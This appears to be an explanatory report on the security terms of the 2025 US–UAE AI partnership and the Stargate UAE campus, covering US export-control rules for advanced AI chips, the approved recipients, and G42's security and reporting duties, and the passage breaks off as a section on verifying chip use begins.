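# Security Terms of the 2025 US–UAE AI Partnership and the Stargate UAE Campus

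## The May 2025 agreement, the campus and the companies involved

In May 2025, the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It opened the way for the UAE to import far more American AI chips than before, in return for promises to guard them and to invest in data centres in the United States. Its main project is the UAE–US AI Campus, a group of data centres planned for Abu Dhabi with a total electrical capacity of five gigawatts (GW). At full capacity, the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, a cluster of chips linked to work together for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

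President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), from the U.S. Department of Commerce, describes a ten-square-mile site running on nuclear, solar and gas power. American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks, would use it to serve customers within 3,200 km, where nearly half the world's population lives. The next day, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a four-paragraph notice of the government-to-government framework, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). In it, the United States pledges to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", starting with a 1 GW data centre on the campus, and the two governments agree to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to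 set up a working group within 30 days.

A week later, on 22 May, six companies announced the 1 GW cluster under the name Stargate UAE in a joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). They expected its first 200 megawatts (MW) to go live in 2026. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI described it as the first site abroad for Stargate, its programme of very large data centres, and credited "close coordination" with the US government.

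### Who builds, owns, operates and uses the site

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the project. Its shareholders include the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Khazna, G42's data centre developer, is building the campus, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

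The joint release divides the remaining work among the American partners. OpenAI and Oracle, a cloud and database company, will operate the cluster. Nvidia supplies the chips in its GB300 systems. Cisco provides the network and its "zero-trust" security, which requires every user and device to prove its identity before getting access. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is listed as a partner but has no stated task.

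Ownership is less clear. Chavez (2025) writes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that G42 reportedly owns and funds Stargate UAE. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, lists G42 only as the "likely" owner of the chips. None of the partners has published the contracts.

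"Operate" is the least clear of these words. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on 15 May that American companies would operate the data centres. Chavez interprets the arrangement as the UAE owning and operating the facilities through G42, while American firms run the AI systems inside them. He noted in October 2025 that the details of operational governance were still pending. Operating the facilities covers the doors, the power supply, the cooling and the people who replace failed parts, while running the AI systems covers the software and the choice of which customer's work runs on which chip. Public documents do not establish how these responsibilities are divided at Stargate UAE.

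Epoch AI names OpenAI as a user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the joint release that the platform would also let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models. The partners have not disclosed how they will split capacity between OpenAI's worldwide business and Emirati customers. The other four gigawatts of the campus had no announced users in October 2025. That month, a G42 executive told a conference that the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers, Maccioni reported for Reuters.

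### Why the chips need American permission

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. It can attach conditions, such as who may use the chips or what records the recipient must keep. Shipping without a required licence breaks US law.

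Washington controls these chips because computing power is one of the main inputs to advanced AI, and because the United States and its allies hold a large lead in designing and making the hardware. Combs's *UAE chip deal* quotes Ben Buchanan, who served in the Biden administration, as concluding that the country "should be careful where we send this". The main worry is China, whose military could benefit. The Biden administration had written a worldwide rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It put the UAE in the second, where buyers could get advanced chips but less easily than buyers in close allies such as Britain or Japan. The rule was to take effect on 15 May 2025, the day the campus was announced, but the Trump administration had said a week earlier that it would rescind it. The Republican-led House Select Committee on China objected that deals with Gulf states "without a new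 chip rule in place" gave China an opening. A rule for the UAE came in July 2026, and it lets certain companies buy chips without asking for permission each time.

Three separate dangers run through the debate over the campus, and a safeguard against one may do little about another.

*Diversion* is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. For example, a dealer might buy servers for Abu Dhabi and ship them on to China. Counting the chips on site is a reasonable way to check for it.

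*Remote access* lets a customer in another country rent time on the chips over a network to train or run a model. Because the chips stay in the building, counting them would not reveal this use. The safeguard therefore has to cover customers and what they do with the machines.

*Host control* is a state's power over any data centre on its territory. The state can cut the electricity, give orders to staff, send in police, or demand data. It might also try to copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. None of this requires a smuggler or a foreign customer.

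### What the official texts contain on security

The published commitments are brief. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the White House reported that the UAE would "further align their national security regulations with the United States", with strong protections against diversion. According to the Commerce Department's release, the UAE commits to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology". The department adds that the two governments will strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, a banking term for establishing who a client really is, and that the computing power is for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The Emirati notice mentions "joint commitments" and "robust US security standards" but doesn't list the commitments or name the standards.

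Of the three dangers, this wording explicitly addresses diversion and covers remote access through the customer checks, but it does not mention host control. Lutnick's assurance that American companies will operate the data centres comes closest to addressing that danger, but how much protection it offers depends on how those companies and G42 divide the work, which has not been published.

On 28 May, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, gave a few more details in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). He promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments" under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. This is the UAE's own description of its duties, and the full framework remains unpublished. Because the details were not public, ChinaTalk's *About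 That AI Middle East Deal* concluded only that the safeguards might be strong enough to justify the deal. Five months later, Chavez still found the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them unresolved.

### The reported chip quota and the matching investment

The agreement's best-known number, 500,000 chips a year, does not appear in any of these official texts. Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report that Malay Mail carried on 15 May 2025, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025 through at least 2027 and possibly to 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that might build data centres in the UAE. G42's share alone would have been three or four times the computing power available to the whole country under the Biden rule.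 Bloomberg had reported the same annual figure two days earlier in *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), which Fortune carried.

Both reports described a draft. Reuters' sources warned that the terms could change, that opposition inside the US government was growing, and that a later working group would decide which chips counted as advanced and what security requirements applied. It is safer to treat the quota as a well-sourced account of what negotiators were considering in mid-May, although later articles often present it as settled.

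The Emirati investment has firmer official backing, though its terms are loose. According to the White House, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This is part of a wider pledge, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Press accounts differ on how the American investment would match the Emirati one. Reuters' sources spoke of one similar facility in the United States for each one that G42 builds at home, while Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* described a dollar-for-dollar match. Matching gigawatts would require a different investment from matching dollars, because land, power and labour cost different amounts in the two countries. The White House's wording also does not specify when the American data centres must be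 built, or whether lending money to a project that would have gone ahead anyway counts.

### How many chips five gigawatts can hold

Two estimates from May 2025 allow a check on the scale. The companies gave no chip count for the first 200 MW, so The Times of Israel worked one out from the market research firm TrendForce's figure of about 140 kilowatts (kW) for a GB300 server with 72 chips:

- 200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 1,400 servers
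- 1,400 servers × 72 chips ≈ 100,000 chips

Combs reported that Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated the whole campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kW a chip for 5 GW, the same as for 100,000 chips at 200 MW. The figure is good enough as a rule of thumb, but the match is only rough support for it because the two calculations involve different chips and later generations will draw different amounts of power.

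It also shows how the reported quota relates to the buildings. Half a million chips a year would need about 1 GW of new capacity a year, so the quota would fill the campus in five years. G42's 100,000 would fill 200 MW a year, exactly the first phase of Stargate UAE, and the full gigawatt would take five years of G42's whole share. In October 2025, however, G42 expected to finish the gigawatt in three. On those numbers G42 could not have filled the cluster on time from its own allocation, and some of the chips would have had to come out of an American company's share, presumably Oracle's. (Chavez gives around 100,000 chips for the entire gigawatt. At 2 kW each that is a fifth of what the power would support, and the figure looks like the one for the first 200 MW.)

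In September 2026, Reuters put the cost of the gigawatt at $30 billion (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Epoch AI projects $37.9 billion.

### Construction up to December 2026

Work began in 2025 and has moved quickly, but the first phase has been delayed. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 workers were on site (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later said there were more than 7,000 workers and over 100 cranes running day and night (Aletihad, 2026). By early September 2026 Khazna was telling Bloomberg that the first phase was "on track" for the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East's data centre push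 endures under the cloud of war*). G42 told Reuters that month that work was progressing as planned, although Reuters' sources expected the later phases to move to other sites after Iranian attacks on the UAE.

Emirati officials have given a larger figure for 2026 than Khazna's 200 MW. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the "first 500-megawatts coming online in 2026", and officials quoted in GDN Online's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* also spoke of a 500 MW first phase. Neither source explains the difference. The smaller figure is more believable because Epoch AI found two partly built 100 MW halls in satellite imagery from November 2025, with no clear sign of others, and estimates that such a hall takes about a year and a half to build.

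The ambassador confirmed a first delivery of Nvidia chips to the UAE in May 2026, without saying where the chips went. It is unclear whether the first phase of the campus is running. No report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, shows the site as under construction with no capacity in operation, but its latest satellite image was then a year old. Epoch AI projected that the first two halls would be operational on 1 December 2026, based on the pace of building and on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

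The campus may not keep the Stargate name. Fattah and colleagues reported that its first phase no longer carried the name, at a time when OpenAI had pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects. OpenAI told them only that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. OpenAI is still active in Abu Dhabi. In November 2026 it signed a series of agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20–30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Those deals are better evidence of OpenAI's interest in Emirati customers and capital than of how much of the campus it will eventually use.

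## Who in the UAE may receive advanced chips, and on what legal basis

When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, every shipment of advanced AI chips to the UAE needed an American export licence, even if the buyer was Microsoft or Oracle. Since 10 July 2026, a short list of recipients can receive these chips without a licence, but everyone else in the country still has to apply for one.

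### The licence requirement before July 2026

The UAE needed licences for AI chips because BIS's Export Administration Regulations placed it in Country Group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. When BIS restricted AI chips, it required a licence for destinations in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Countries in those groups were exempt if they also belonged to A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies, or to the smaller group A:6.

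The regulations also divide the chips into classes. The code 3A090.a covers the most powerful class, including the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and 3A090.b covers a less powerful class. Servers built around either kind have matching codes. Nvidia's GB300 belongs with the ".a" items. BIS later used a different legal mechanism for each class.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a second licence requirement. Its three-tier rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for ".a" chips going anywhere in the world. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the worldwide requirement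 stayed in the regulations, but BIS went back to enforcing the older one for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. Shipments to Abu Dhabi therefore still needed a licence.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any business headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever its local office is. The Biden rule's uncertain status had put this requirement in doubt, and BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary, whatever country group the UAE is in.

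### From the announcement to the first chips

The May 2025 agreement did not itself license any exports, so exporters still had to apply to BIS. The press reported the first approvals under the deal in October 2025, when Tom's Hardware and others wrote that Washington had cleared Nvidia to ship to the UAE. These licences reportedly covered only American companies with data centres there, so G42 was still waiting. Microsoft says it obtained licences for the UAE under the Biden administration as well as the Trump administration.

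On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Both were receiving approvals to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

The most natural reading is 35,000 for each company, though the sentence could also describe a shared total. At the rough figure of 2 kW a chip:

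- 35,000 chips × 2 kW = 70,000 kW, or 70 MW

That would fill about a third of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, and it is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters' sources had mentioned for G42 in May. If the two companies had to split the total, G42's share would be smaller still. The authorisation might have been a first instalment, since the department promised to "continue to support" such exports, but its statement gave no schedule for more.

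Authorisation and delivery are also separate steps. The first delivery that the Emirati ambassador confirmed, in May 2026, came six months after G42's approval, and no public source links it to a particular licence.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS replaced most of this arrangement on 10 July 2026. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS justified the change by citing the two countries' military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. It said the chip provisions carried out the May 2025 framework. BIS did not seek public comment, which the export control statute does not require. It expected exporters to file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and to save $950 in paperwork. That estimate covers all goods, so chips can have accounted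 for only some of the 50 applications. There had been few chip licences, though some were very large.

The rule first removes the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4. This mostly affects military and dual-use goods. For example, an exporter can now send a drone subject to missile-related controls to a trade show in the UAE under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence if the shipment meets set conditions. The goods remain controlled, but exporters can use more exceptions to ship them.

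The chip licence requirement that BIS was actually enforcing depended on the UAE's membership of D:4. Unless another provision applied, removing the UAE from that group would have let almost anyone in the country import GB300 servers without a licence from that day.

BIS closed the gap in two ways. For the less powerful ".b" chips, it rewrote the regulation so that the licence requirement names the UAE directly. For the more powerful ".a" chips, it relied on the Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement, which it had ignored for more than a year but never removed. BIS announced that it would enforce this requirement against the UAE, except for recipients it had approved. Covington points out that BIS did not amend the requirement's wording. Both the duty to get a licence for ".a" chips and G42's exemption from it therefore rested on BIS's explanation of how it would enforce an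 old text. That was a weak legal basis for investments of this size, and it lasted only four months before BIS deleted the text.

The rule also adds the UAE to Country Group A:5. Countries in that group can normally use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers a wide range of sensitive goods, including military items and some satellites. BIS limited the exception in the UAE to approved bodies, so the new listing does not give ordinary Emirati companies access to it.

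According to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, "the Country Group upgrade does not by itself free up AI chip exports". Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* likewise stresses that BIS kept the old licence requirement by naming the UAE expressly. Early coverage tended to focus on the loosening of controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the change would create revenue opportunities for American technology firms. That is true for sales to the approved recipients, but the law firms' reading is more useful for everyone else.

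### The approved entities

A new annex to the regulations, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, lists the eligible recipients. It grants two separate permissions, one for advanced computing items and one for STA, and not every recipient has both.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, and contractors and grantees of the agencies |
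| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives other notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

The supplement does not limit the number of chips. G42's November 2025 authorisation capped its purchases under that approval at 35,000 chips, but neither that figure nor the reported 500,000 a year appears in the July rule. The export regulations allow G42 to import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it while its approval lasts. The unpublished agreement between the governments could still contain a quota.

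The approval does not depend on the campus either, so the licence-free status seems to cover G42's other data centres as well. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, and a note allows approved recipients to take deliveries at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to deliveries under STA, for which neither company qualifies, but this looks like a drafting error.

Of the six companies that announced Stargate UAE, G42, OpenAI and Oracle have approval. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank do not, which matters only if one of them is to receive or use the chips in the UAE. Khazna, G42's data centre developer, is not named in the approvals either. BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but did not use such general wording for G42. Khazna does not need approval if it only provides the building and electricity, but apparently would if it took delivery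 of the servers for its own use.

Government agencies have a blanket approval, so BIS does not have to list each ministry. The supplement does not specify whether "government agencies of the UAE" means only the federal government or also the departments of individual emirates. The answer could matter for Abu Dhabi, which has a large administration of its own.

### Who counts as a recipient

A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" have approval. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, and the end users are those who finally use them. A buyer who only pays for the goods, or an intermediary who only forwards them, does not need approval.

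The word "all" prevents an approved company from acting as a front for an unapproved one. If Core42, which is approved, orders servers and installs them at an Emirati bank that is not approved and will run them itself, the shipment needs a licence. Core42 would also need a licence to hand the servers to the bank after using them for a year, because the regulations cover transfers within the country.

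It is less clear what happens when the bank rents computing time and the servers stay with Core42. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was outside its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, the bank never receives the chips and probably isn't an end user. The list would then control who may possess the servers, and the companies that run them would mostly decide who their cloud customers are. This reading is more plausible, because otherwise Microsoft would probably have to check that every client was on the list before selling cloud services from a data centre in the UAE.

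### How BIS can add names, and the special position of MGX

A company that wants approval asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. The Defense Department, which helps review ordinary export licence applications, has no stated role. Approval can cover chips, STA or both. American companies not on the list can use the same procedure.

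For STA, BIS promised to assess US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's ability to comply and its track record. It published no separate test for chips. The rule also does not state what happens if the secretary misses the deadline.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, still needs licences for advanced chips, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. This statement appears in the explanatory part of the rule, not in the regulation itself, and BIS could attach conditions to each licence. Critics of the administration dispute the favour shown to MGX because of its business ties.

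### The controls that apply even to approved entities

Approval removes the licence requirement based on destination, but the requirements in part 744 of the regulations, which depend on who will use an item and for what, still apply. BIS made this explicit in the July rule.

In July, two of these controls mattered most for AI chips. One is the requirement for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The other, from May 2025, covers training AI models for such companies. An exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For example, Nvidia can normally ship to Core42 without a licence, but it would need one if it knew that Core42 would train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency.

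The weak point of such a control is that it depends on what the exporter knows. The exporter has to find out what a customer's customer intends to do, and a model trained for an innocent purpose may later be used for a different one. A licence application at least gives officials a chance to ask about the intended use before the chips are exported.

### Changes after July 2026

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) shows that the list was the same on 26 August 2026 as on the day BIS published it. Whether BIS has approved anyone since then is unconfirmed.

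The law around the list has changed more than the list itself. On 14 July, the day the UAE rule appeared in print, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Four months later BIS issued a broad new rule anyway, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and affects the UAE in two ways.

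BIS's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs adds a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Because the requirement is in part 744, and approval under Supplement No. 8 gives no exemption from that part, it should bind G42 and Microsoft in the UAE as much as anyone else. It limits their choice of cloud customers only with respect to companies headquartered in these countries.

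The November rule also deletes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had used in July to keep ".a" chips for the UAE under licence. According to Morrison Foerster, a licence is still required for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and is newly required for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UAE left D:4 in July and is not one of the five newly added countries. Taken literally, this description would mean that anyone in the UAE can now receive a GB300 server without a licence, unless a part 744 control applies.

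BIS almost certainly did not intend to remove the licence requirement for ".a" chips going to the UAE. Its summary presents the requirement for the five countries as an addition to "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors", which in July included those for the UAE. The July amendment for the weaker ".b" chips names the UAE, so under the literal reading those chips would need a licence while the stronger ".a" chips would not. That reading would also make much of Supplement No. 8 pointless. But the legal answer depends on how BIS reworded the paragraph on ".a" chips, section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions the UAE in this connection, so an exporter would want to check that paragraph before relying on either reading.

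Another part 744 measure, which BIS introduced in September 2025, extended certain controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended it that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension makes little difference for chips in the UAE as long as the July system stands, because an affiliate that is not on the approved list needs a licence anyway.

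### Five cases under the rule

These cases assume that BIS kept the UAE's licence requirement for ".a" chips in November, and that no part 744 control applies.

If Nvidia shipped GB300 servers to an OpenAI subsidiary in Abu Dhabi to run ChatGPT, it would need no licence, because OpenAI is on the list, its approval extends to its subsidiaries, and the subsidiary would be both the ultimate consignee and the end user. Stargate UAE is probably arranged differently, since G42 reportedly owns the cluster. If G42 received the servers and OpenAI and Oracle used them, the shipment would still need no licence, because all three companies are approved. But the exemption would then also depend on G42's approval. If that lapsed in April 2027, later shipments to G42 would need licences even if OpenAI were the only user. A joint venture would be harder to judge, because the supplement does not state how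 large a share OpenAI must hold for a company to count as its subsidiary.

Core42 can also receive the servers without a licence if it installs them in its own cloud, because the list includes it by name. Its permission is narrower than OpenAI's. BIS expects the American companies to use STA for items such as the thermal imaging cameras they need to secure their data centres. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that Core42 cannot use STA. Core42 might therefore need a licence for the cameras even when it needs none for the GB300 servers.

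An Emirati ministry also needs no licence, and its approval has no expiry date. The approval covers the Ministry of Defense as well as, for example, a health ministry that wants to analyse scans, but it does not extend to contractors. If a private firm takes delivery of the servers and runs them on a ministry's behalf, that firm may be the ultimate consignee or an end user, in which case the shipment would need a licence. A ministry can avoid this by hiring Core42 or Microsoft, which gives the approved companies an advantage in bidding for government work.

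A state-owned company that is not on the list, such as the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, needs a licence because the supplement expressly excludes state-owned corporations from the approval for government agencies. ADNOC could apply for a licence for a particular shipment, or ask BIS to add it to the list, which would also cover later shipments. It could also rent computing time from an approved company. Under BIS's traditional view of cloud services, this would not need a licence, so the exclusion mainly prevents ADNOC from possessing the hardware itself.

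MGX is not on the list, so it needs a licence to receive or use the chips. It can expect BIS to review its application favourably. As an investment fund, however, MGX will more often finance chips than operate them. If it finances a data centre in the UAE and the servers go to Microsoft for Microsoft's own use, MGX is neither the ultimate consignee nor an end user, so the shipment needs no licence even though MGX is not on the list.

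## The security and reporting duties placed on recipients

When the Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 in November 2025, it required the company to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". These licence conditions are unpublished. The department said only that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, so some details may still have been open at the time. Outsiders have to infer the duties from a private contract, G42's press releases, diplomats' statements and the general export regulations. The July 2026 rule put many of the duties in doubt, because it lets G42 receive chips without the licences that imposed them.

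### What the licences probably required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues an export licence to the exporter, not to the buyer abroad. Under section 750.7 of its export regulations, the exporter is responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. The exporter must send those conditions in writing to the party concerned and, if the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgement. For example, the exporter would have notified G42 in this way of a duty to screen cloud customers. Licences normally last four years, and BIS can change, suspend or revoke them without notice.

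A month before G42's approval, Chavez expected licences for the UAE to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable logs, and give the United States a right to inspect. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that licences limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. Both accounts fit the controls that G42 advertises, which a company spokesperson described as "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

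The conditions are fairly clear in outline, but the details that would make them strict or lax are unknown. These include whether inspectors could arrive unannounced, how much Chinese ownership would disqualify a customer, and how often G42 had to report. The reporting duty could mean anything from a yearly spreadsheet to a live data feed.

### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

The oldest known set of duties predates the campus. In April 2024, Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, took a seat on its board, and signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with the company. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, though both governments had input into the negotiations.

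The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is unpublished, but Chavez reconstructs much of it from company statements and press reports. They promise to comply with US export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. G42 has to establish who its customers are and exclude Chinese ones. The agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on an Emirati court.

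Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", a separately locked area inside a G42 data centre for advanced chips and model weights. A licence that the US government approved in September 2024 led to a similar division of work, in which G42 provides the building and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside it under restrictions on access and use.

The agreement's main limit is that it seems to cover only the systems Microsoft operates in G42's data centres. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE. Enforcement also depends on Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and would be taking its own business partner to arbitration. But Microsoft needs Washington's goodwill for its exports everywhere, so it has a strong reason not to overlook a serious breach.

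### The Regulated Technology Environment

The most relevant controls on chips that G42 itself owns are those in its Regulated Technology Environment. In its release on the November 2025 authorisation, G42 (2025) said this system would govern the chips and described it as approved under Commerce Department and BIS "guidelines". That could mean that BIS examined and approved the system, or only that the system follows guidelines BIS had issued. BIS does not mention the system in the July 2026 rule or the accompanying press release.

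The State Department has said more, acknowledging G42's progress in building its "already operational" system after American and Emirati officials met on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is good evidence that the system exists and is in use, but it is not a test result.

Semafor gives the most concrete description of the controls in G42's data centres. The computing equipment is physically separate from all other systems, including security cameras and cooling. Otherwise, a hacker who broke into a poorly protected cooling controller could use it to reach the servers. The hardware comes only from Western countries, and the encryption follows FIPS 140-2, a US federal standard. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. It also monitors activity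 in real time, partly to spot customers whose use of computing power suggests they are training a very large model.

In February 2026 G42 published its own, more general list: physical and network access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures to keep regulated work separate. It linked them to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department. The catalogue covers, for example, who may open an account, how long to keep logs and how to vet suppliers. US federal agencies choose its low, moderate or high set of controls depending on how much damage a breach would cause.

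G42 claims only that its controls align with the catalogue's "principles". It does not state which set of controls it applies or who has assessed them. An organisation could follow the principles and fall well short of the high set, which would be the natural choice for a cluster holding the weights of OpenAI's best models.

The audits and outside validation that Ambassador Al Otaiba promised in May 2025 are equally hard to judge, because neither government has publicly named an auditor or released a finding. ANI's *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* (2026) reports that he again described "active oversight by both governments" a year later. His 2025 statement also applied the system to all "approved UAE organizations" that acquire regulated American technology. Read literally, this would now include the Emirati ministries and armed forces, which can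 receive chips without a licence, but no published American text requires them to adopt the system.

### The common operating picture

In late February 2026, G42 announced an addition to these controls that would let others see how it uses its American chips. It presented the plan as a contribution to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on secure technology supply chains that the UAE had joined in January. The plan centres on a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that gives everyone involved the same current information. According to G42, it would provide continuous, verifiable information about where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Cryptographic records would track work on the clusters down to individual "tokens", apparently the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes.

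Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the plan's announcement was significant because "it sets a pilot" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He was more cautious about what the system would achieve, saying it "could allow American policymakers to actually have total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership*). He was referring to clusters that G42 owns and uses, so chips that Microsoft or Oracle own in the UAE would apparently fall outside the system. Helberg also called it "a voluntary framework", according to the UAE Embassy.

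Public statements disagree about whether the system is running:

- In November 2025, G42 wrote that the licensing of its chips built on a common operating picture already "developed" with the United States. It may have meant only a shared understanding between the governments.
- In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" the framework.
- In April 2026, the State Department described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" the idea, Bloomberg Law reported.
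- On 1 July 2026, the Emirati commercial attaché in Washington wrote that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" of the chips (Almheiri (2026), in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*).
- The UAE Embassy, on a page that mentions the July rule and is therefore later than the attaché's article, writes that G42 "is piloting" it.

The system was probably still a pilot in the second half of 2026. The attaché used the present tense, but she was probably describing what the system is for, since her own embassy later described it more modestly. It is also unclear who can see the data. The State Department used "U.S. partners" for those developing the system with G42, which suggests companies, so Emirati officials who promise visibility to "US partners" may not mean that BIS has direct access to the data.

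### What such a system could prove

G42 has not published a technical design, but established methods give a fair idea of what is possible. Suppose an American official wants to check a server with 72 GB300 chips that G42 has registered at the campus.

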